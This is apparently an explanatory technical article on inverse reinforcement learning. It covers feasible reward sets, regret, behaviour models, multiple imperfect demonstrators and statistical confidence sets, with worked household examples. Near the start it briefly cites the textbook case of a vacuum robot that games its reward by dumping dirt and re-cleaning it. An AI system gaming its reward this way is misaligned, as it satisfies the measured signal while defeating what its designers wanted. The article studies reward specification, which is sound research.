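# Policies that are near-optimal under every reward consistent with demonstrations

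## Learning what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number for how good each action is in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is given and the algorithm has to find the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for this problem. It also identified the central difficulty, which it called degeneracy, that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal.

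People study this problem partly because rewards are hard to write by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article from 2018, gives the example of driving, where a designer would have to list everything a good driver does and then decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Rewards for simple tasks can also go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case of a vacuum robot that earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

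Many methods deal with degeneracy by picking one of the rewards consistent with the demonstrations and treating it as correct. A more cautious approach keeps all of them and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does nearly as well as possible under each one.

### States, actions, value and regret

The standard model of a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of starting in each state, a transition model, and a reward function. For a household robot, a state might include which room the robot is in and what is in the fridge. The transition model gives the probability of each next state after a particular action in a particular state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

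A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function r assigns a number to each state-action pair. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) measures a policy by its expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the process never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded.

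There is another way to write this total, and most of the theory uses it. A policy's occupancy measure, written d, records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t

The factor 1 − γ makes all the entries of d add up to 1. The value of the policy is then its occupancy measure multiplied by the reward and summed:

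value of π under r = the sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × r(s, a)

This equals the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ, an identity that *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses to turn planning into a linear program. Since 1 − γ is the same for every policy, the scaling doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Suppose a robot starts in the hall, walks to the kitchen on its first step and stays there forever, with γ = 0.9. The pair "in the hall, walk to the kitchen" has occupancy 0.1, and "in the kitchen, stay" has occupancy 0.9. If each step that begins in the hall earns 0.2 and each step that begins in the kitchen earns 1, the value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92. Adding up the discounted rewards directly gives 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.2, and multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives the same value, 0.92.

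The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so to evaluate one policy under a thousand different rewards, one can compute its occupancy once and multiply it by each reward. Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because a policy can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. These balance conditions are linear equations, so Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, treat the possible occupancy measures as the points of a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. They treat the best policy for a given reward as the point that lies furthest in the reward's direction.

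Regret is how much a policy falls short of the best one:

regret of π under r = the largest value any policy achieves under r − the value of π under r

Kim and colleagues call the same quantity the suboptimality gap. A regret of zero means the policy is optimal. In the example, a robot that never leaves the hall has value 0.2, and therefore regret 0.72. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do values and regrets, so a phrase like "regret of at most 0.05" has a fixed meaning. Regret depends on both the policy and the reward. Staying in the hall has zero regret if the reward is highest there.

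### From behaviour back to reward

In the inverse problem, the states, actions, transition probabilities and some of the demonstrator's behaviour are known or can be estimated, but the reward is unknown. Inferring it requires an assumption about how the reward influences the demonstrator's actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls this assumption a model of behaviour. The simplest model is that the demonstrator acts optimally. Others allow a limited amount of regret, or assume that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best.

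None of the common models is enough to identify a single reward, even if we know the demonstrator's policy exactly. If we assume the demonstrator behaves optimally, the simplest example of this ambiguity is a reward that is the same everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so it is consistent with any behaviour and gives no guidance.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every state-action pair raises the value of every policy by 0.1, because occupancies sum to 1, so no regret changes. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a setting where a person has the same hidden reward in every task and each task adds a known reward. They proved that only constant shifts are harmless in this setting. If two candidates for the hidden reward differ by anything other than a constant, their sets of optimal policies differ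 in some task. Two rewards can therefore fit a demonstration equally well but have different sets of optimal policies in a later task.

Several methods use a rule to choose among the rewards consistent with the demonstrations. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives, while maximum-entropy methods select the reward that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the demonstrations. These rules produce a single usable reward but add no evidence that it is the demonstrator's own.

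The inferred reward is a model of the person, and the robot's job is to score well under it on the person's behalf. Even if the inference is correct, the robot should not adopt the reward as its own preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that the person wants coffee, which should not make the robot want coffee itself.

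### Copying behaviour and inferring reward

A robot could also copy the expert's actions without inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning does this with supervised learning, using the demonstrations to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two approaches using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no examples to learn from for junctions the expert never visited. A robot that infers the reward might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and could then plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

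Small errors compound when a policy is trained to copy an expert. If the policy drifts slightly off the expert's path, it reaches states that are rare in the data, predicts the expert's actions less well there, and drifts further. One remedy is to let the robot act, have the expert label the states it reaches with the actions the expert would take, and train again. This works as long as an expert is available to label them.

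Copying is still the right answer when the same task repeats. Amin and colleagues note that an agent that has seen one optimal demonstration can then mimic it from that point on and never needs the reward. A policy's value is the inner product of its occupancy measure and the reward, so if two policies have nearly the same occupancy measure, their values are nearly the same under every reward between 0 and 1. The gap is at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancies. A policy that closely matches an optimal demonstrator's occupancy therefore has almost no regret under any such reward that explains the demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives a similar guarantee for an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward but still performs close to the expert as measured by that reward.

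The argument for inferring the reward is that it remains useful when the environment changes. The source environment is where the demonstrator acted, and the target environment is where the learned policy will act. They differ when, for example, a robot trains in simulation but works in a real building, or when an option is no longer available. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function carries over. Ng and Russell go further and call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

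That argument holds for the true reward, but the robot has only a set of candidate rewards. Lazzati and Metelli stress that these can lead to different optimal policies in the target environment. Planning with an arbitrarily chosen candidate therefore relies on luck, and they cite several experiments in which policies learned this way failed to generalise.

### A choice between drinks

A household robot can serve three drinks, A, B and C. A reward function describes how much a person likes each drink, using three values, a, b and c, each between 0 and 1. The robot sees the person take A when offered A and B. Later, A has run out, and the robot has to bring the person either B or C.

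Each occasion is a Markov decision process with one state and one step, so the occupancy measure is the probability of serving each drink. If the robot serves B with probability p and C otherwise, the value of its policy is p × b + (1 − p) × c. Its regret is the difference between the larger of b and c and that value.

If the person chooses optimally, the observation shows that a is at least as large as b, but not by how much. It puts no limit on c, because C was not available. Every triple of numbers between 0 and 1 with a ≥ b fits the observation, which is half of all such triples. The table lists five of them.

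| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Better of B and C | Regret of serving B | Regret of serving C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | B | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | C | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | C | 1 | 0 |

All five rewards fit the person's choice perfectly, but they differ on what to serve next. The worst mistake the scale allows is serving C under the fourth row and serving B under the fifth.

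Copying the person's choice does not help, because the robot can no longer serve A. It might instead avoid B, since the person chose A over B, but the person may like B almost as much as A and detest C.

Without limits on the rewards, such as 0 and 1 here, how badly a policy might do is unbounded. If we multiplied the second row by 1,000, it would still explain the choice of A, but the regret of serving B would rise from 0.7 to 700. Lazzati and Metelli face the same problem when they look for the best policy in the worst case.

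Other changes to the environment would have caused no trouble. Suppose A and B were still available, but one order in ten for A produced B. Ordering A would then be worth 0.9a + 0.1b, which is at least b whenever a is at least b, so ordering A is optimal under every reward that fits. The robot would not need to know the person's tastes any more precisely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given use.

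More demonstrations would also help, if the robot could arrange them. Watching the person choose once between B and C would show it which to serve. Amin and colleagues showed that an agent free to design the tasks can learn the hidden reward to any accuracy by a form of binary search, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. The robot with the drinks can't design tasks, so it has to act on the one choice it saw.

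When A and B were on offer, serving A had zero regret under every reward that fits the demonstrations. When B and C are on offer, the question is whether the robot can find a policy that does well under every one of those rewards. More generally, given an environment and a set of demonstrations, we ask whether a single policy has regret of at most ε, a small number we choose, under every reward that explains what the demonstrator did.

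## The set of rewards that explain the demonstrations

In the drinks example, the rewards that explain the person's choice are the triples with a ≥ b. When actions also affect what happens later, the condition has to account for those effects. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) calls a reward feasible if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it, and the feasible reward set is the set of all such rewards. This definition assumes that we know the environment and the demonstrator's policy exactly. Estimating them from samples adds error.

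### No action beats the demonstrator's

Let V(s) be the expected discounted total reward from state s onward when the demonstrator acts. Unlike the policy values above, this total does not include the factor 1 − γ. Let Q(s, a) be the total if someone first takes action a in state s and the demonstrator acts from then on. The Bellman equation splits Q into the reward now and the reward still to come:

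Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V(s′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation uses the transition probabilities. Ng and Russell's condition for optimality is that no action beats the demonstrator's. For every state s:

- Q(s, a) = V(s) for each action a that the demonstrator sometimes takes in s
- Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for each action a that the demonstrator never takes in s

The condition covers only one departure from the demonstrator's policy at a time, but this is enough to guarantee that the policy is optimal. If a plan departs from the policy several times, we can undo the last departure without lowering the plan's value, then the one before it, and so on until we are back at the demonstrator's policy. The argument extends to plans that never stop departing because discounting makes the effect of distant departures negligible. If every inequality is strict, the demonstrator's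 policy is the only optimal one.

Metelli and colleagues turned this test into a formula that generates the rewards. Write ζ(s, a) for V(s) − Q(s, a), the loss from taking a once. This penalty is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and at least zero for the rest. Substituting the Bellman equation for Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × the expected value of V(s′) − ζ(s, a)

The reward for an action is the value of the current state, minus the expected value of the next state, minus a penalty if the demonstrator never takes the action.

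Conversely, the formula gives a feasible reward for any choice of a number V(s) for each state and a non-negative penalty for each action the demonstrator doesn't take. For the actions the demonstrator does take, the formula reduces to the Bellman equation for the demonstrator's value. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the chosen V is the demonstrator's value. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) extended the result to tasks with a fixed number of steps, where V and ζ can differ from step to step.

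With 10 states, 4 actions and a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, we can choose 10 values, one for each state, and 30 penalties, one for each action the demonstrator does not take there. That makes 40 free numbers, as many as there are entries in the reward table. Lazzati and Metelli make the same count for the general case. The demonstrations therefore rule out whole regions of rewards but do not fix any of these numbers. The penalties are free because, as Metelli and colleagues explain, seeing an expert take an action shows that the action is optimal but not how much worse the others are.

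### What the set contains

Setting every V(s) to c/(1 − γ) and every penalty to zero gives a reward of c everywhere, so the set always contains every constant reward. Multiplying V and ζ by the same positive number multiplies the reward by that number, so the set also contains every positive multiple of any reward in it.

Changing V while keeping the penalties fixed is called potential shaping. It adds Φ(s) − γ × the expected value of Φ(s′) to the reward, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Along any path, the −γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the Φ from the next, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

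For example, suppose a person in the hall can walk to the kitchen and make tea, or walk to the study and read. Either way the task ends after two steps, and γ = 0.9. The person makes tea. The table shows one reward that explains this, and the same reward after shaping with a potential of −0.5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the kitchen | 0 | 0.45 |
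| Make tea | 1 | 0.5 |
| Walk to the study | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Read | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Discounted total, kitchen then tea | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Discounted total, study then reading | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The person walks to the kitchen only for the tea under the original reward, but also enjoys the walk under the shaped reward. No behaviour in this house can distinguish the two explanations, because each route has the same total reward under both.

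Now suppose someone locks the kitchen, so anyone who sets off for it ends up in the study. Under the original reward, setting off for the kitchen is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, less than the 0.66 for walking straight to the study. Under the shaped reward, the same choice is worth 0.45 + 0.36 = 0.81, which is more than 0.66. A robot that plans with the shaped reward when the original is correct therefore loses 0.3. Shaping is harmless as long as the transition probabilities stay the same, but it can change the best policy when they differ between the source and target environments.

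### States the demonstrator never visits

The person making tea never enters the study. Suppose the study also has a sofa, so that someone there could read or take a nap. Metelli and colleagues require the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, including the study, so to apply their definition we would need to know what the person would do there. A recording of someone making tea does not show this, but they assume that the learner can ask the expert about any state.

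Lazzati and Metelli require only that the demonstrator's policy earns the largest possible total reward from the starting state. This is equivalent to checking that the demonstrator's actions are optimal in the states the demonstrator reaches. The check must compare actions assuming the best possible behaviour follows each one, because a different action may lead to a state where the demonstrator's policy is poor or unknown.

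This weaker requirement barely constrains the rewards in the study. If making tea has a reward of 1 and walking to the kitchen has a reward of 0, the reward for walking to the study plus 0.9 times the best reward available there must be at most 0.9. This doesn't determine whether reading is better than napping. Reading could have a reward of 1,000 if walking to the study has a reward of −900. Even if rewards must lie between 0 and 1, reading can have a reward of 1 as long as the walk has a reward of 0. A robot that starts in the study therefore learns almost nothing from the demonstration about what to do.

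The reward can take any value in states that no policy can reach from the start. For example, drink C was unreachable when only A and B were on offer.

### A cone cut by a normalisation

The feasible set is a convex cone. Let d_E be the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The demonstrator is optimal from the initial state distribution under a reward r if the sum of d_E times r is at least as large as the sum of d times r for every other possible occupancy measure d. Each comparison is a linear inequality in r with zero on one side, so if two rewards satisfy all of these inequalities, their sum and any positive multiple of either do too.

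The cone of consistent rewards is unbounded, so papers normalise the rewards to bound it. Kim and colleagues use non-negative rewards that add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. Other papers keep each reward between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1. The choice affects what counts as a small regret. A regret of 0.01 is minor when each reward can be as large as 1, but substantial when the rewards for 40 state-action pairs add up to 1, because the average reward is then only 0.025.

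To test whether a reward is in the set, we could compare the demonstrator with every policy that always takes the same action in a given state. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, of these. Linear programming gives a much shorter test. A reward is feasible if we can find a number v(s) for each state such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of v(s′), for every s and a

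(1 − γ) × the expected value of v at the start = the sum over all s and a of d_E(s, a) × r(s, a)

The first line makes v an upper bound on what any policy can earn. The second requires the demonstrator to reach that bound, so no policy does better. Linear programming duality guarantees that such a v exists whenever the demonstrator is optimal. In the example, 40 inequalities and one equation replace the million comparisons.

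The slack in each inequality, v(s) minus the right-hand side, is again the penalty ζ(s, a). For any v, the left side of the equation exceeds the right side by the average slack over the demonstrator's visits, so the equation holds only if the slack is zero at every state-action pair the demonstrator visits, as in the explicit formula. Because all the conditions are linear, standard solvers can also search the set efficiently, for example to find the reward that most favours one policy over another.

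### Four models of behaviour

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. Suppose a person offered drinks A and B takes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. An optimal person would do this only if the drinks were equally good. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that under the optimal model, only whether the expert ever takes an action matters, not how often.

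Other behaviour models also use how often the demonstrator takes each action. A soft-optimal demonstrator maximises reward plus λ times a bonus for acting unpredictably. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the total reward from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. Unlike the soft-optimal demonstrator, it ignores its own future randomness when evaluating actions. A fourth model assumes only that the demonstrator's regret is at most a tolerance ε.

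Lazzati and Metelli write the first three sets in a common form, and the fourth takes the same form in Kim and colleagues' linear program. Each reward is the sum of V(s) − γE[V(s′)] and one more term, where V can be any function of the state.

| Behaviour model | Additional term in the reward | Range of (a − b) for the 80/20 choice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 for actions taken, −ζ(s, a) for the others | 0 |
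| Soft-optimal, λ = 0.5 | λ × log of the action's probability | 0.69 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | β × log of the action's probability divided by that of the likeliest action | 0.69 |
| Regret of at most ε = 0.1 | −ζ(s, a) for every action, where ζ averages at most ε over the demonstrator's visits | −0.125 to 0.5 |

The last column applies each model to the drinks. Under both probabilistic models, A is ahead by 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69. They agree here because there is only one step. Under the tolerance model, if A is better, the person loses (a − b) on 20% of occasions, so A can be ahead by at most 0.5. If B is better, the person loses (b − a) on 80% of occasions, so B can be ahead by at most 0.125. Depending on the model, the same behaviour is evidence of indifference, a strong preference for A, or something in between.

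The probabilistic models give much smaller sets. Every action has a nonzero probability, whose logarithm fixes the penalty, so only V remains free. With 10 states and 4 actions, 10 numbers are free instead of 40. The set excludes constant rewards unless the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random, and it excludes rescaled rewards if we know λ or β. Potential shaping remains, so even if we knew exactly how a soft-optimal person chooses, their demonstrations could not show the robot whether they enjoyed the walk to the kitchen itself. If the person doesn't choose as the model assumes, the smaller set may not contain the true reward.

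The tolerance model assumes less, but it makes sense only with a normalisation. Multiplying a reward by a small number shrinks every regret in proportion, so any reward fits any behaviour if we make it small enough. For example, if all rewards lie between 0 and 0.1, no policy can have a regret above 0.1. The set for a positive tolerance is therefore not a cone, although it is still convex.

### Adding imperfect demonstrators

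One optimal demonstrator does not show how bad the actions it doesn't take are. A second demonstrator who takes some of those actions and still does reasonably well provides part of that information. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) studied one optimal expert and several worse ones. They assume that all the experts share a reward and that we know an upper bound ξ on how far each of the worse ones falls short of the best.

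Suppose a friend with the same tastes carelessly takes drink B, and we know that the friend loses at most 0.2 in reward by doing so. The optimal person's choice shows that a ≥ b, and the friend's choice shows that a − b ≤ 0.2. Of all reward triples with values between 0 and 1, 50% fit the optimal person's choice alone and 18% fit both choices.

In longer tasks, each additional expert puts a linear limit on the penalties. The penalties for the worse expert's actions, weighted by discounted visits, can total at most ξ from any starting state. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty could otherwise be as large as 10. If an expert with ξ = 1 always takes an action the optimal expert never takes, the limit on that action's penalty falls to 1. If the expert takes the action only a tenth of the time, the limit can be ten times higher. An expert adds no new limit if it behaves exactly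 like the optimal one or if its ξ is at least 1/(1 − γ).

Kim and colleagues drop the assumption that the expert is optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared tolerance, and a reward stays in the set if every demonstrator's regret under it is within that demonstrator's tolerance. The set is the intersection of the individual sets, so adding a demonstrator never enlarges it. In the linear program, all demonstrators share the same v and each adds one inequality. The true reward stays in the set if the declared tolerances are correct. If the tolerances are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them gradually, but a tolerance that is too small can remove the true reward.

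A new demonstrator strictly shrinks the set exactly when its regret exceeds its declared tolerance under some reward in the current set. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Let α be the share of the new demonstrator's occupancy on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and let n be the number of pairs the earlier demonstrators visited. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's tolerance is below α/n.

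The proof uses a reward of 1/n on each of the n state-action pairs that the earlier demonstrators visited, and 0 elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but a new demonstrator with a fraction α of its occupancy on other pairs falls short of optimal by α/n. If the tolerance is smaller than α/n, adding the new demonstrator removes this reward from the set. With 10 visited pairs and α = 0.3, the threshold is 0.03. The division by n comes from requiring rewards to sum to 1. If each reward must instead lie between 0 and 1, the proof can use a reward of 1 on every visited pair, and the threshold is 0.3.

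### Recovering an optimal demonstrator's rewards

Kim and colleagues then ask how close the intersection is to the feasible set of an unobserved optimal demonstrator. They measure the gap as the largest regret of that demonstrator's policy under any reward in the intersection. A gap of 0.05 would mean that the policy is within 0.05 of the best under all of those rewards.

Their first recovery theorem covers data that include a near-optimal demonstrator. The gap is at most a demonstrator's tolerance plus the sum of the absolute differences between that demonstrator's occupancies and the optimal ones. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the sum is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.15. The same bound holds for any weighted average of demonstrators.

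Another theorem aims to avoid requiring a near-optimal demonstrator. A reward under which the optimal policy has regret above δ is excluded if, under that reward, the optimal policy beats some demonstrator by more than the demonstrator's tolerance minus δ. The demonstrator's regret is the optimal policy's regret plus that lead, so it exceeds the tolerance. The theorem states this condition by comparison with a second reward, under which the optimal policy is optimal and the demonstrator's regret is within δ of the tolerance. If the data contain a suitable demonstrator for every reward that gives the optimal policy regret above δ, the gap is at most δ.

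This requirement is hard to meet. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee in the morning by 0.4 and soup to salad in the evening by 0.4, and each choice counts for half. One demonstrator always takes tea and salad, and another always takes coffee and soup. Each has a regret of 0.2 and a declared tolerance of 0.2, and together they show every correct choice. If both preferences are reversed, each demonstrator still gets one choice right and one wrong, so each still has a regret of 0.2 and the reversed reward stays in the set. Tea and soup is the worst combination under the reversed reward, with a regret of 0.4.

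The theorem requires a demonstrator who does worse than the optimal policy, but nobody can under the reversed reward. The same problem arises whenever the optimal policy never takes some available action. A reward that is positive only for that action makes the optimal policy the worst available. No demonstrator can satisfy the theorem's condition for this reward, so δ cannot be smaller than the optimal policy's regret under it, however many demonstrators we add. Other constraints may still remove the reward, but we cannot use the theorem to show that they do.

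The experiments are more encouraging. Kim and colleagues built a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals and gave each demonstrator knowledge of just one. Their algorithm selects the reward in the set under which the demonstrators most outperform a weak baseline policy. The optimal policy's regret under the selected reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy method, regret barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew all the previous portals and one more, regret fell from 0.428 to 0.002, compared with a fall from 0.594 to 0.330 for maximum entropy. These results support the rule for selecting a reward, but they do not measure the worst reward left in the set, which is what the theorems bound.

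### Where likelihood methods go wrong

Maximum-entropy methods with several demonstrators usually fit one reward to all the data by maximum likelihood. Kim and colleagues constructed a case in which this approach fails badly. There are two actions, and the first is better. One good demonstrator takes it 99% of the time and has a tolerance of 0.01. Many bad demonstrators always take the second and have a tolerance of 1.

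A tolerance of 1 rules nothing out, so the bad demonstrators have no effect on the intersection. The good demonstrator alone limits the second action's lead to about 0.01 under any reward in the set. The likelihood method counts each bad demonstrator as weak evidence for the second action, so enough of them outweigh the good demonstrator. If the method treats the good demonstrator as ten times as sensitive to reward as the bad ones (inverse temperatures of 10 and 1), then by the formula in the proof, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to put the second action ahead by at least 0.5.

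The method fails here only if it gives the bad demonstrators a positive sensitivity, fixed in advance. With a sensitivity of zero, the model would treat their choices as random and ignore them. The example therefore counts against one way of turning tolerances into probabilities, and a likelihood method that identified the bad demonstrators as uninformative would avoid the failure. Kim and colleagues give a similar example for methods that learn from rankings. The method there assigns all the reward to a mediocre action, because two demonstrators who mostly take that action both rank above a bad one, and the ranking does not compare them with the best demonstrator.

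Intersecting the sets never removes constant rewards, since they fit any behaviour. This is a problem for an algorithm that has to select one reward, because it might select a constant one. Constant rewards are harmless for a robot that needs low regret under every reward in the set, because every policy has zero regret under them.

To avoid useless selections, Kim and colleagues can also require a minimum slack in the linear program for every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited. A policy's regret is then at least the minimum slack times the share of its occupancy on those pairs, minus the smallest declared tolerance. Constant rewards are excluded if this bound is above zero for some policy, but they stay in the set if the minimum slack is no larger than the smallest tolerance. The requirement also treats an action's absence from the data as evidence against the action, even if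 it was never available, as with option C for the person choosing between A and B.

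## From finite data to a confidence set over rewards

Both ambiguity and sampling error leave us uncertain about the reward. Ambiguity would remain even if we could watch the demonstrator in the same environment forever. Sampling error arises because we have to estimate the demonstrator's policy and the transition probabilities from a limited number of observations, and it shrinks as we collect more.

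Suppose a person offered drinks A and B takes A 20 times in a row. If we treat this as the person's exact policy, the feasible set contains every reward with a ≥ b. But the person might like the two drinks equally and take B 5% of the time, in which case the correct set contains only rewards with a = b. Such a person has a 36% chance of never taking B in 20 choices. More observations would reveal the mistake. But if the person always takes A, even a million observations would not determine which of the rewards with a ≥ b is the true one.

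A confidence set over rewards has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty. It is computed from the data and contains the true reward, or a close match, with a stated probability, such as 95%. Unlike a Bayesian posterior, it does not rank its members by probability.

### How estimation errors reach the reward

Most of the theory covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and no discounting, so total rewards can be as large as H when each reward is at most 1. As before, a choice of values V and penalties ζ generates each feasible reward. To find its counterpart in the estimated set, we can keep the same V and ζ and put the estimated transition probabilities and policy into the formula. The two rewards then differ only because of errors in the estimates. Lindner and colleagues bound the difference for each state s and action a:

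difference in reward ≤ ζ(s, a) × the error in the policy + the sum over next states s′ of V(s′) × the error in the probability of s′

Suppose walking from the hall leads to the kitchen 80% of the time and to the study otherwise, but we estimate 74% from a limited number of walks. If the kitchen has a value of 1 and the study 0.4, the true expected value after the walk is 0.88, and our estimate is 0.844. The matching reward for walking must therefore be 0.036 higher in the estimated environment. The bound is larger, at 0.06 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.084, because it adds the sizes of two errors that partly cancel in the actual difference.

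Lindner and colleagues measure the error in the policy by the difference in the action's probability. Metelli and colleagues (2023) set the error to 1 if we misclassify whether the demonstrator ever takes the action, and to 0 otherwise. The two measures agree for deterministic policies, but only the second works in general, because under the optimal model it matters only whether the demonstrator ever takes an action.

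To use the bound, we replace the unknown errors with a statistical margin. With rewards between 0 and 1, Lindner and colleagues use

margin = (H − h) × the smaller of 1 and 2√(2ℓ/n), where ℓ = log(24SAHn²/δ)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, h is the number of steps already taken, n is the number of samples for the state-action pair at that step, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, ℓ is about 25.3. The margin is 0.45 at the last step and 2.25 at the first, which is too wide to constrain a reward already known to lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 25,000 samples at the last step and 770,000 at the first. Early steps need more data because an error in estimating where an action leads affects all later rewards.

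The theorem matches each truly feasible reward to one estimated reward. Lindner and colleagues also write that the margin holds for any pair of rewards from the two sets, but this cannot be true, because the constant rewards 0 and 1 belong to both sets whatever the data, and they differ by 1.

The matching reward can also fall outside the allowed range. If the true reward for the walk were 1, the matching reward in the example would be 1.036. Metelli and colleagues fix this by dividing the whole matching reward by 1 + e, where e is the largest error in any entry. The rescaled reward remains feasible and differs from the true reward by at most 2e/(1 + e), roughly twice the original error.

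### When a small error changes the whole set

This matching works because the reward can vary freely with the state, the action and the step. Metelli and colleagues showed that the matching can fail under common restrictions on the reward. Suppose bus 1 goes to the park 51% of the time and to the market otherwise, while bus 2 goes to each half the time. If a person chooses bus 1 and the reward depends only on the destination, we can infer that they like the park at least as much as the market. But if we estimate that bus 1 goes to the park only 49% of the time, we would infer that they like the market at least as much as the park.

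With rewards between −1 and 1, the true reward might be 1 for the park and −1 for the market. The closest reward in the estimated set is 0 for both, an error of 1. The same error can occur if the true probability is 50.1% or 50.01%, so no fixed amount of data is enough to rule it out. The problem disappears if the reward can also depend on the bus, because we can keep the destination rewards and add 0.02 for riding bus 1, which makes the choice optimal again.

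Metelli and colleagues found similar jumps when the reward must be the same at every step, and when every action the demonstrator avoids must be worse by a minimum amount. In the second case, the estimated set can be empty. They note that these examples are evidence against using estimated transition probabilities as if they were exact, but don't show that such rewards are impossible to learn. An alternative is to keep every reward that fits at least one transition model within the margin of error, which gives a large set that contains the true reward. If the margin for bus 1 runs from 48% to 52%, that set includes rewards that favor the park and rewards that favor the market.

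### Accuracy in both directions

An estimated set can be wrong by leaving out rewards or by including too many. The usual criterion therefore has two parts:

- every reward in the true feasible set has a close match in the estimated set
- every reward in the estimated set has a close match in the true feasible set

Lindner and colleagues compare these to recall and precision. A set of all possible rewards has perfect recall but is useless. Precision is perfect if the set contains only the zero reward, but that leaves out almost everything. When a robot needs low regret under every reward in the set, poor recall is more dangerous because the set may omit the true reward. Poor precision makes the robot guard against rewards that the demonstrator could not have.

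Metelli and colleagues combine the two parts into one number, the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other set. They measure the distance between two rewards as the largest difference in any entry. In the drinks example, when the correct set is a = b and the estimated set is a ≥ b, recall is perfect. But the estimated set contains the reward with a = 1 and b = 0. The closest reward in the correct set has a = b = 0.5, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.5.

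If two rewards differ by at most ε in every entry, any policy's total reward over H steps differs by at most Hε between them. A policy that is optimal under one reward therefore has regret of at most 2Hε under the other. With 5 steps and ε = 0.1, the regret is at most 1, out of a possible total of 5.

A robot that relies on the whole set of rewards also needs a guarantee that covers all of them at once. If each reward separately has a 95% chance of a close match, the data could still mislead us about some reward almost every time. Metelli and colleagues require accuracy for every reward simultaneously, while earlier analyses, including that of Lindner and colleagues, covered a reference pair of rewards, one from each set.

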